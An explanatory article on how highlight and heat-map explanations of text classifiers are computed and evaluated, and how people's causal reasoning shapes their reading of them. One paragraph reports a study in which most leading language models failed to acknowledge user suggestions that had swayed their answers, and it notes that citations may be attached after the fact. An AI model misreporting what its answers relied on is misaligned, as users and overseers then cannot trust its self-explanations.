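# How people read highlighted words as causes in explanations of text models

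## What a highlight explanation is

A highlight explanation marks the words in a text that mattered to a computer model's decision about it. For example, an email filter might colour the phrase "claim your prize" in a message it has moved to the spam folder. Such markings come from interpretability, or explainability, a branch of machine learning that tries to make the decisions of complicated models understandable to people. They look simple, and people readily take them as an account of what caused the decision. Researchers now study how much of that account is in the marking and how much the reader adds.

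### Tokens, highlights and heat maps

The simplest model to explain in this way is a text classifier, a program that assigns a text to one of a few fixed categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Developers train it on many texts whose category they know instead of writing its rules by hand. Training produces a very large set of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why the classifier chose a category.

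A classifier takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Learning to Explain* (2026) describes the steps for BERT, a widely used language model from Google. BERT splits the text into tokens and puts a special marker in front of them. The marker collects information from the tokens through a stack of layers, and a small component at the end turns the marker's final state into a category.

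A highlight is a binary mask h over the input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), which has one entry per token. The mask has a 1 for each token marked as important and a 0 for every other token. The elementwise product h ⊙ x keeps the marked tokens and blanks out the rest. This definition comes from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about the mismatch between what highlights convey and what people take from them.

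Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) give an early example in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. A website user reviewed a beer and gave its appearance five stars. In their view, a model that predicts this rating should also highlight the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", but not the remarks about aroma.

A heat map is a graded highlight. It gives every token a score, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where each aᵢ is a real number, and shows higher scores in stronger colour. Some methods also give negative scores to tokens that count against the decision.

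Choosing a cut-off turns a heat map into a highlight, but it can discard a lot of information. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network to produce graded masks for another, which sorted DNA sequences by organism. The classifier splits a sequence into tokens, much as a language model splits a sentence. Its balanced accuracy for the genus was about 72% on full sequences and 70% with the graded mask applied. When the researchers rounded every mask value to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 41%, even though about two thirds of the tokens had values above one half and were therefore kept. Perhaps the faint tokens still carried information, or perhaps blanking them produced sequences unlike any in the training data. Either way, the two-colour picture is not a harmless simplification of the graded one.

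### How the marks are made

Most highlights come from scoring methods that developers apply to a trained model after it has made its decision. Sun (2026) sorts these methods into several families in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

The simplest method deletes, masks or replaces a token and measures how much the model's output changes. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.92 probability of being positive, but only 0.55 without the word "delicious". The score of "delicious" is then 0.37.

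Gradient methods measure something similar without editing the text. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the output would change if those numbers shifted slightly. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for such methods, describes gradients as the limit of ever smaller perturbations.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, a method that builds a simple stand-in for the classifier. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a linear formula that uses the presence or absence of a limited number of words to predict the classifier's output. Each word's score is its coefficient in that formula.

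Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a token's effect over the possible combinations of other tokens being present or absent. They differ from plain deletion when words duplicate each other. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either word alone makes the classifier answer "negative", then deleting just one changes nothing, so both score zero under deletion. Shapley values split the credit equally between them. Two heat maps of the same decision can therefore disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

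Some tools take their scores from attention weights, the numbers that set how much a model draws on each of the other tokens when it processes a given one. These weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, but researchers have long disputed whether they reflect what a decision depended on. Explaining a model that writes text takes a further step, because the model produces its output one token at a time and each output token can have its own heat map over the prompt. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) computes scores for each next token from both gradients and attention, then aggregates them over the steps of the answer.

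In a select-predict model the marking is part of the decision process. A selector, m_s, receives the full text and outputs a mask. A predictor, m_p, receives only the marked tokens and outputs the decision. The model as a whole is

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

and the highlight is h = m_s(x). Lei and colleagues introduced this design and trained the two components together. They never showed the model which words people would mark. Training penalised wrong predictions, long selections, and selections made of scattered words instead of phrases. On the beer reviews, 96% of the words that the selector picked for appearance lay in sentences that annotators had labelled as describing appearance, against 81% for an attention-based method and 38% for a simpler classifier. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) kept the two networks and added a way to fix in advance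 how much text the selector may take. The attraction of the design is that unmarked words never reach the predictor. They do reach the selector, which causes trouble of its own.

Language models can also mark passages as citations for their own answers. Anthropic sells this as a feature for developers who use its Claude models. Its announcement described the citations as references to the passages that Claude "uses to generate responses" (Anthropic, 2025), while its current documentation, *Citations*, describes them as passages that "support each claim". These properties differ, because a passage can support a sentence that the model would have written without it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches a citation that fits.

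Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured how well models report what their answers depended on. They asked each question once with a user's suggested answer and four times without it. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was included and at most once in the four runs without it. Nine of eleven leading models credited influential suggestions in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited them in 71% of cases, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The study tested users' suggestions and a closing line of acknowledgement, so it does not give an error rate for marked passages. Its results do make it unsafe to assume that the source a model points to is what its answer depended on.

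### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers repeatedly confused the two and that this is dangerous.

A highlight explanation can be accurate about a classifier and still be a poor argument about the topic of the text. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of messages held back from training. For one message, LIME marked "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have nothing to do with religion. The marking is useless as an argument about the message's topic, but it seems to have been accurate about the classifier, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages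 and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. If a tool marked "God" and "belief" in the same message instead, most people would accept that marking at once, and it would hide the classifier's reliance on headers.

Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case is a convincing but wrong highlight shown to someone who acts on it. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning.

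Researchers usually test plausibility by comparing an explanation's marks with marks that people made on the same texts. Some methods, such as the one in *Learning to Explain*, train on human marks to make their scores plausible. Making explanations more plausible can make them less accurate about the model. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models explained their decisions by editing the input so that the decision would change. Guiding the models with rationales in the prompt brought the edits closer to what people would point to, but made them less faithful.

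Tests of faithfulness do not rely on human opinion. If a highlight is faithful, erasing the marked tokens should lower the model's confidence in its decision (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those tokens should preserve the decision (sufficiency). Both tests use text with gaps, which is unlike the text the model trained on, so the model's output may reveal little about the original decision. Huang and Chan found another problem in softer versions of the tests, which keep or drop each token at random according to its score. A method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share. For select-predict models, researchers have settled for a structural criterion, under which a highlight is faithful if the marked text was provably the only input to the predictor.

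"Faithful" also has a looser meaning. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) calls a citation faithful when it supports the claim it follows, whether or not the model relied on it.

An explanation that improves users' decisions is not necessarily faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary heat map that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust decisions with coloured commas and make better decisions themselves, even though the marks would misrepresent how the model reached its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complicated model is perfectly faithful, and they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

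### Disputing, debugging and taking advice

In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg write that people use highlights to dispute a decision, debug a model, and take advice from a model.

Somebody who disputes a decision can object that the model wrongly ignored an unmarked word, but this is sound only if "unmarked" means "unused". They can also object that the marked words should have led to another outcome, which requires that the decision really rested on those words. Software that claims to detect AI-written text is a current example. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) presents a detector that marks the tokens behind its verdict, for users including teachers investigating academic misconduct. It acknowledges evidence that existing detectors are biased against non-native English speakers, so a student under suspicion would have good reason to argue with those marks. Commercial detectors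 work at the level of sentences. According to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), GPTZero gives predictions for single sentences and Copyleaks tags them. A coloured sentence there may be a separate verdict on that sentence rather than a reason for the verdict on the essay.

A developer debugging a model wants to know whether it used the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, because the repairs differ, so the developer has to understand which step the highlights describe. The newsgroup headers are a clear example of a model using the wrong part. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* ranked words from Chinese clinical notes by Shapley value to check whether a classifier had picked up clinical context or only keywords, and flagged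 one of the top ten terms, "meniscus injury", as a possible artefact. Debugging tools now also cover models that write text. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that draws a heat map over the prompt and then has another language model explain the map in prose, so readers don't have to interpret it entirely on their own.

Highlights are hardest to interpret when the model is giving advice, because the reader does not know the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor whose model predicts flu and marks "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for it and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. The doctor may use the marks to decide where to look, or may trust the prediction more if the marks are where a doctor would expect them and less if they are not. In both cases, the doctor must know what a mark means and whether the marks are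 complete.

Medical coding, the work of assigning standard diagnosis codes to hospital records, shows why completeness matters. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) studies records averaging around 2,000 words and separates evidence that is sufficient for a code from the complete evidence for it. One marked sentence could be either sufficient or complete evidence. Sometimes there is nothing to mark. An automated search in *From Documents to Spans* (2026) found supporting passages for 78.2% of code assignments and none in the available discharge summary for 20.6%.

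All three uses depend on information that a mask of ones and zeros does not contain. Sun illustrates this with a fact-checking model that compares a claim about the Rodney King riots with a piece of evidence. The most important tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A reader who sees these words highlighted knows that they mattered but has to guess how. The highlights do not show that the name in the claim matched the name in the evidence, whether the verdict would have changed without "California", whether the three words would have been enough by themselves, or whether the model selected them before or after it reached a verdict.

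## How people explain events and behaviour by causes

A reader who has to guess how highlighted words mattered will probably reason the way people do when they explain other events. Philosophers and psychologists studied those habits long before anyone highlighted words to explain a text classifier. They asked when people see motives in behaviour, what people compare an event with, which of its many causes they mention, and what listeners infer from the cause mentioned.

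### Motives in moving shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures.

They asked a first group of 34 people only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has planned to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight. The exception described the events almost entirely in geometric terms, though she also called the large triangle "he" towards the end.

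A second group of 36 women was told to treat the shapes as persons and answer questions about them. Of these, 97% used words such as "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 92% wrote that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. The first group is better evidence that people see motives spontaneously, because the second group's instructions asked for persons and one question assumed that the triangles fought. The second group's agreement is still informative, because nobody had told these women which shape was the bully. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories differed much more. The large triangle was a prisoner in one story and a father quarrelling with his wife over a child in another.

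Some of these readings depend on simple features of the movement. When the large triangle moves quickly up to the small one and stops on contact, and the small one immediately moves off in the same direction, viewers see a blow. The order of the movements determines which shape viewers see as hitting the other, so playing the film backwards swaps the roles. When two shapes move one behind the other without touching, viewers see the rear shape chasing if they take it as the source of the movement, or the front shape leading if they take that one as the source. Because both shapes seem to move under their own power, Heider and Simmel called this psychological rather than physical causation.

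The motives viewers see depend even more on context. Fourteen women in the first group explained why the disc entered the house. Eleven wrote that it was hiding or running to shelter, two that the large triangle pushed it in, and one that it did not want to be with the large triangle. The disc's movement is the same in each explanation. Heider and Simmel concluded that viewers infer a motive from what the other shapes do and from what happens before and after, because they cannot read it from the movement itself.

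Researchers now distinguish causal attribution from social attribution. Causal attribution assigns a chain of causes to an event, such as the triangle striking the wall and the wall breaking. Social attribution assigns beliefs, goals or intentions to whatever produced the behaviour. For example, 34 of the 36 women in the second group wrote roughly that the triangle broke the wall because it was furious that the other two had escaped. The psychologist Bertram Malle later divided explanations of behaviour into finer categories, and Jacovi and Goldberg applied social attribution to highlights.

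### Why this rather than that

Suppose Elmo drinks a glass of water and somebody asks why. "He was thirsty" is a good answer if the alternative was drinking nothing. It is a poor answer if the alternative was tea, because thirst is just as good a reason to drink tea. "There was no tea in the house" explains why he drank water rather than tea, but not why he drank anything.

The alternative outcome in such a question is called the foil, and people often leave it unsaid. They tend to ask why something happened when it surprised them, and the foil is then usually what they expected.

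Foils help explain why people accept different explanations of the same event. Lipton's *Making a Difference* discusses an example in which a peasant blames a famine in India on the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for failing to store enough food. Both can be right, because the drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves may explain why India had one when other countries did not.

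Lipton's rule for answering such questions is called the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite a causal difference between P and not-Q (the fact that Q did not happen). That difference consists of a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. In Lipton's example, Smith has paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, his syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis does not explain the contrast, although it is still a cause of his paresis.

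The condition resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic of a controlled experiment. Mill compared a case where an effect occurs with one where it does not. If the cases share every possible cause except one, that one is a cause of the effect. Mill used this comparison to discover causes, while Lipton uses it to decide which known causes explain the effect.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a different rule, which is to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. His example was his own decision to visit Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. The invitation from Monash explains the choice, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford. His wish to see good friends does not explain it, because he had good friends in both places. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him as well, the Monash invitation would still pass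 Lewis's test but would no longer explain why he chose Monash. It would fail the difference condition, which requires that there be no corresponding event, in this case an invitation from Oxford.

The condition gives the right answer when the question is why Elmo drank water rather than tea. Having water in the house was a cause of his drinking water, and the corresponding event, having tea in the house, is absent. Thirst doesn't explain the contrast because it was equally a reason to drink tea. The condition is harder to apply when the question is why he drank water rather than nothing. Thirst obviously made the difference, but there is only one case, so there is no second one from which a corresponding thirst could be missing. Lipton admits this gap. Similarly, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second case to compare.

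A comparison with yesterday, when Elmo was not thirsty and drank nothing, would supply one. Lipton thinks that such comparisons often stand in for asking what would have been different about Elmo today if he had not drunk. That question is awkward because it requires reasoning backwards from an effect to its past, and many different pasts could have led to his not drinking. Two cases also usually differ in several causes at once, some of which may have opposite effects. Lipton leaves this problem open, and it matters for texts.

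### Picking one cause out of many

Even with a fixed foil, an event has more causes than anyone would list. Cheng and Novick (1991) point out that investigators of a plane crash are unlikely to name gravity as a cause, although the plane would not have fallen without it. The investigators reserve "cause" for things such as a broken part, a pilot's error or a sudden change in the wind, and treat gravity as a condition that merely made the crash possible. Philosophers call this choice causal selection, and psychologists still cite Hesslow's chapter on it, *The problem of causal selection* (1988).

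Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed in 1986 that people pick out abnormal conditions as causes. When a lit match dropped in a forest starts a fire, both the match and oxygen are necessary, but people blame the match because air normally contains oxygen. By this account, people would blame the oxygen in a place where matches were regularly struck and oxygen was almost never present.

"Abnormal" covers both what is rare and what breaks a rule. In one standard story, a receptionist runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor each take one. Assistants are allowed to take pens and professors are not, although both usually do. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem, but are less inclined to if the story allows professors to take pens.

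Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, found that this preference reverses when either cause would have been enough. They started from a formula for how strongly people judge that C caused an outcome E:

strength of C = P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

P(C) is how normal C is, which combines how often C happens with whether it ought to happen. Necessity is the degree to which E would have failed to happen without C. Sufficiency is the degree to which C would still have brought about E if the circumstances had been a little different. The formula is based on the idea that people imagine alternative situations, and imagine normal ones more often. They check whether C was necessary when they imagine it absent, and whether it was sufficient when they imagine it present.

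Suppose C and one other cause, A, both occurred. If E needs both causes, the necessity of C is 1 and its sufficiency is P(A), because C produces E only when A also occurs. The strength of C is then 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A). With P(A) = 0.5, a normal C with P(C) = 0.9 has a strength of 0.55, while an abnormal C with P(C) = 0.1 has a strength of 0.95. If either cause is enough, the necessity of C is 0, because A would have produced E anyway, and its sufficiency is 1. The strength of C is then P(C), or 0.9 for the normal cause and 0.1 for the abnormal one.

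To test the prediction, Icard and colleagues ran two online experiments with 480 recruits each, of whom 426 and 370 passed the comprehension checks. In a typical story, Billy and Suzy both walk into a room with a motion detector. The detector goes off either when it senses more than one person or when it senses anyone at all. Suzy has permission to be there, and Billy does or does not. Participants read one version of one story and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. The second experiment replaced broken rules with unlikely events, such as a high roll of the dice. The mean ratings were:

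| Cause that participants rated | Both causes needed | Either cause enough |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Followed the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely event | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Likely event | 4.58 | 4.67 |

The results in the right-hand column are hard to explain if participants were simply assigning blame. Billy behaved worse when he broke the rule, yet people called him less of a cause. Blame also doesn't seem to apply to dice. The ratings fit the formula, but they do not establish that people sample imagined situations, which Icard and colleagues say needs separate evidence.

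Other researchers dispute how far abnormality can explain which causes people select. Harinen (2017), in *Normal Causes for Normal Effects*, argues that theories based on abnormality systematically fail to predict some ordinary judgments, and that people match normal causes to normal effects. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection*, warns against treating selection as a model for all causal thinking, because it is only one of many kinds of causal judgment. Somebody who says that a highlighted word "caused" a decision may therefore mean that the word stood out, or only that it was one of several contributing factors.

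In real life, people also have to work out what happened before they choose what to mention in an explanation. *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 284 people did both. They used the available evidence to infer the state of variables they could not see, then cited those variables more often than a model combining existing theories predicted. This may be because explainers want to share inferences that their listeners have not made.

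### From the explanation back to the facts

If people select causes in a regular way, a listener can learn something from which cause a speaker mentions. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg's *Inference From Explanation* gives the example of Suzy, who has to pass tests in both anatomy and physiology to enter medical school. Her flatmate knows that she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but has forgotten which. Suzy says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" Most people would guess that anatomy was her weak subject. The flatmate can infer this by imagining each possibility and asking in which one Suzy would have said that.

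The first experiment included 154 of 210 recruits. Some watched videos of two billiard balls, each of which had to get past a barrier to hit a third ball. One barrier let a ball through 80% of the time and the other 20%. The rest watched a version of the motion-detector story. Participants saw both causes occur and chose which one to cite. The abnormal cause was chosen by 89% of participants when the outcome needed both causes, and by 32% when either was enough.

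Participants then learned that someone called Ben had watched a similar scene and cited one cause. They knew how the causes combined and had to judge whether Ben's cause was the normal or the abnormal one, on a scale from 0 (certainly normal) to 100 (certainly abnormal). The average answer was 85 when both causes were needed and 41 when either was enough. Since 41 is close to "unsure", participants inferred strongly that the cause was abnormal in the first case but only weakly that it was normal in the second. Their judgments also closely matched the explanations they had chosen earlier. Because everyone chose an explanation before interpreting Ben's, a wish to be consistent may account for part of the match.

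A second experiment, with 143 of 213 recruits, reversed the task. Participants knew which cause was abnormal and judged whether Ben had seen a scene in which both causes were needed. On a scale where 100 meant certainly yes, their answers averaged 74 when he cited the abnormal cause and 27 when he cited the normal one.

Kirfel and colleagues compare these judgments with Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. In this experiment, 87% of participants had chosen the abnormal cause when both were needed and 33% when either was enough. If both arrangements are equally likely beforehand, the probability that both causes were needed, given that Ben cited the abnormal one, is

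0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

This is close to the average answer of 74. For a normal cause, the paper gives 0.275, which is 1 minus the first result, but the rule gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. People therefore drew the inference in the right direction, but when Ben cited a normal cause, they were less confident than the rule justifies.

Kirfel and colleagues also point out that the inferences would work equally well if everyone had the opposite preferences. If speakers always cited the normal cause when both causes were needed, listeners could learn that habit and use it to interpret explanations, but they would have to know which habit the speaker follows.

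One suggestion is that people have this habit because it directs listeners to the cause most worth changing. Suppose both billiard balls have to get through. The outcome has an 80% chance if the unlikely ball is guaranteed to pass and no chance if it is blocked, a difference of 80 percentage points. For the likely ball, the difference is only 20 points. If either ball is enough, the figures swap, so the likely ball makes the larger difference. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) develops a formal theory in which effects of norms on causal judgments follow from how people communicate. *Show and tell* (Nam, Hughes and colleagues) studies how people combine explanations with their own observations to learn how causes are connected.

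### What this predicts for marked words

In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed this research for developers of artificial intelligence in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He complained that most of them relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He argued that people explain why one event happened rather than another, and that they select a few causes in a biased way. He also argued that people treat explanation as a social exchange shaped by what the listener believes, and that naming causes usually helps more than quoting probabilities.

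None of the experiments above showed people highlighted text, so the following claims about its readers are predictions, some better supported than others.

When a highlight doesn't come with a foil, or point of comparison, readers probably supply their own. Suppose a classifier calls a restaurant review "neutral" and highlights "tasty" and "slow". A reader who expected "positive" will probably take "slow" as the explanation, because it counts against a positive rating. A reader who expected "negative" will probably take "tasty". The foil is easier to guess when a classifier has only two categories, though a reader may still use a different text, rather than the other category, as the foil. Some newer methods highlight words relative to a stated foil, which should reduce the guessing.

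Another prediction is that readers will give unusual words more credit than their scores justify. For example, a spam filter might flag a message only if it contains both "invoice" and "Bitcoin". A deletion method gives both words the same score, because removing either one stops the message from being flagged. In an office where invoices arrive every day, most readers will probably still say that "Bitcoin" caused the message to go to spam. If either word were enough to flag the message, the results of Icard and colleagues predict that readers would tend to choose "invoice" instead, even though both words would score zero under deletion.

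Readers may also infer how the words combined. If only "Bitcoin" is highlighted, the second experiment by Kirfel and colleagues suggests that readers will tend to think the filter also needed something else. That inference would be reasonable if a person had given the explanation, but a scoring method does not follow people's shared habits for choosing which words to mention. The inference would therefore be unsupported, and readers could not easily tell. This prediction is tentative because participants in those experiments chose between two causes and two possible arrangements, whereas an email can contain hundreds of tokens that interact in ways nobody has described to the reader.

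Finally, readers may infer a cause they cannot see, such as what the filter "thought" the sender wanted. The tendency to cite unseen causes suggests this, as do the stories about the triangles. The film is less direct evidence, because Heider and Simmel thought viewers took its shapes for persons because they seemed to move by themselves, and highlighted words do not move. If readers do see intentions in a highlight, they probably attribute them to the model that made the decision and not to the words.

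## Three readings of a highlight: cause, contrast and sufficient reason

Someone who says that certain words "mattered" to a classifier could mean that the decision would have been different without them, that they favoured the chosen category over a particular alternative, or that they were enough to secure the decision whatever happened to the rest of the text. Each claim has a formal definition, and researchers can test it on a model. The three claims often identify different words, and even when they identify the same words, they support different conclusions about the model.

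### A headline with three possible categories

A hypothetical classifier adds up points for Business, Sport and World and assigns each headline to the category with the highest score. The scores start at −0.5 for Business and 0 for the other two. "Shares" adds 2 to Business and 2 to World. "Sponsor" adds 2 to Business and 2 to Sport. "Club" adds 1 to Sport, "minister" adds 1 to World, and other words add nothing.

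The headline "Minister says club sponsor sold shares" gets 3.5 points for Business and 3 each for Sport and World, so the classifier outputs Business. The table shows the results when the classifier receives only part of the headline.

| Words the classifier receives | Business | Sport | World | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full headline | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | Business |
| Without "shares" | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | Sport |
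| Without "sponsor" | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | World |
| Without "club" | 3.5 | 2 | 3 | Business |
| Without "minister" | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | Business |
| Only "shares" | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | World |
| Only "sponsor" | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | Sport |
| Only "shares" and "sponsor" | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | Business |

A token is a but-for cause if removing or replacing it would have changed the decision. If m(x) is the model's decision on the text x, and x∖i is the text without token i, the condition for removal is

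m(x∖i) ≠ m(x)

"Shares" and "sponsor" are both but-for causes of the Business decision. "Club" and "minister" are not.

The contrastive reading needs a foil. Let s_P(x) be the score of the chosen category P and s_Q(x) the score of the foil Q. Token i favours P over Q if P's lead over Q is larger with the token than without it:

[s_P(x) − s_Q(x)] − [s_P(x∖i) − s_Q(x∖i)] > 0

"Shares" increases Business's lead over Sport by 2 points but doesn't affect its lead over World, because it adds as much to World as to Business. "Sponsor" increases Business's lead over World by 2 points but doesn't affect its lead over Sport. So "shares" is the answer to "why not Sport?" and "sponsor" to "why not World?". When the foil is Sport, "sponsor" fails Lipton's difference condition, as Elmo's thirst did when the foil was tea.

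A sufficient reason is a set of tokens that secures the decision without the rest of the input. To make this exact, one has to specify a set Z of altered texts that the claim covers. The set of tokens r is then sufficient if

m(z) = m(x) for every text z in Z that keeps all of r

Definitions usually add that r must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it is sufficient, because otherwise the whole text would always qualify. Suppose Z contains every text that results from deleting words from the headline. Then "shares" and "sponsor" together are the only minimal sufficient reason. Neither word is sufficient alone, but as long as both remain, Business has 3.5 points and neither competitor can have more than 3.

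A highlight that marks only "shares" is therefore a correct answer to "why Business rather than Sport?". A reader who takes it for a sufficient reason will expect the classifier to output Business whenever a headline contains "shares", but given that word alone, the classifier outputs World. A reader who wanted to know why the classifier chose Business rather than World will also be misled, because "shares" did not help rule out World.

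### When either word is enough

The but-for causes in the headline happen to be the same words as the sufficient reason. The two differ when a text contains more support than a decision needs. Suppose another classifier calls a review positive if its score exceeds 0. The score starts at −1, and "superb" and "wonderful" add 2 points each, so a review containing both words scores 3. Deleting either word leaves a score of 1, which is still positive, so neither is a but-for cause. Yet each word is a sufficient reason, because the score is at least 1 as long as that word remains. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

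A highlight that marks only but-for causes would mark nothing in this review, because removing either "superb" or "wonderful" alone would not change the positive classification. The blank highlight would wrongly suggest that the praise played no part. A highlight of one minimal sufficient reason would mark only one of the two words, and the choice between them would be arbitrary. Someone disputing the decision might then show that "superb" was sarcastic, only to find that the review is still classified as positive without it.

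One remedy is to apply the but-for test to groups of words. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) defines a necessary reason as a minimal part of the input that is essential for sustaining the decision. Suppose a model approves an application if it has property A and at least one of B and C, and the applicant has all three. The sufficient reasons are "A and B" and "A and C". The necessary reasons are "A" and "B or C", where the second fails only if both B and C are removed. In the review, the necessary reason is "superb or wonderful". The headline has two separate necessary reasons, "shares" and "sponsor", and one sufficient reason, "shares and sponsor". A plain highlight of two words looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the decision requires both words or only one.

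### Measuring changes in confidence

Researchers who evaluate highlights usually measure how much the model's confidence changes, rather than whether its decision does. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the standard formulas for the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. If j is the category that the model predicts, p_j is the probability that it gives this category, and r is the highlighted text, then

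comprehensiveness = p_j(x) − p_j(x∖r)

sufficiency = p_j(x) − p_j(r)

Here x∖r is the text without the highlighted tokens, and p_j(r) is the probability when the model receives only those tokens. Both scores measure lost confidence, so a good highlight has high comprehensiveness but, confusingly, low sufficiency.

Suppose the classifier turns the headline's points into probabilities in the usual way, by taking the exponential of each category's points and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Business then has a probability of 0.45. It falls to 0.10 without "shares" and "sponsor", which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.35. With only those two words it rises to 0.69, so the sufficiency is −0.24. The sufficiency is negative because "club" and "minister" supported other categories, so removing them makes Business more probable.

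Comprehensiveness supports a but-for claim about the highlighted words as a group, but not about each word. For the review, the usual two-category formula, 1 / (1 + e^−score), gives a positive probability of 0.95 for the full text and 0.27 without "superb" and "wonderful". The comprehensiveness of the pair is 0.68, though removing either word alone would not change the decision. Irrelevant words in a highlight can also go undetected. Adding "says" to a highlight of the headline would change neither score, because "says" adds nothing to any category.

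The sufficiency score supports a claim about the model's confidence, which is weaker than a claim that the decision is secure. "Shares" alone gives Business a probability of 0.35, so its sufficiency is 0.10, but the output changes to World. "Superb" alone gives a positive probability of 0.73, so its sufficiency is 0.22, and the decision stays the same. "Shares" therefore gets the better (lower) score, although it fails to secure its decision. Neither ERASER measure uses a foil, so neither can show which category a word helped rule out. Jacovi and Goldberg developed a separate search for highlights that answer a contrastive question.

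To score heat maps, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093. Random scores gave 0.058 and 0.330, so LIME was clearly better than chance. On a dataset of short sentence pairs, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, LIME's sufficiency was 0.389, which is worse than on the film reviews but better than the 0.487 from random scores. The same score can therefore be good for one dataset and bad for another. DeYoung and colleagues offered the measures as a starting point and did not claim they were the best available.

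### What sufficiency scores reveal about the marked words

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether a low sufficiency score shows that the words people marked are especially informative. They trained four language models, each with 110 to 160 million parameters, on 14 versions of tasks such as detecting arguments, hate speech and names. Unlike DeYoung and colleagues, they calculated sufficiency from the probability of the correct category, which is not always the one the model predicts.

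They expected marks with low sufficiency scores to be the most useful for training. To test this, they trained each model with and without an extra penalty that pushed its attention weights towards the marked words. Across datasets, BERT tended to gain more from marks with low scores (correlation −0.49), but this result came from only six tasks and was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none.

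For individual texts, the pattern was reversed. The marks helped BERT most in detecting arguments about topics absent from its training data. On that task, the version trained with the marks correctly classified 95% of the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores, but only 33% of the tenth with the lowest. On the task where the marks helped BERT least, the figures were 69% and 54%. For the other three models, on the tasks where each gained most from the marks, the gap between the highest and lowest tenths ranged from 1 to 75 percentage points.

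Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score measures the effect of the unmarked words, and they suggest calling it "contextual impact". In one of their examples, a model is more confident that a film review is positive when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the full sentence. The score is negative because the rest of the sentence counts against the correct answer.

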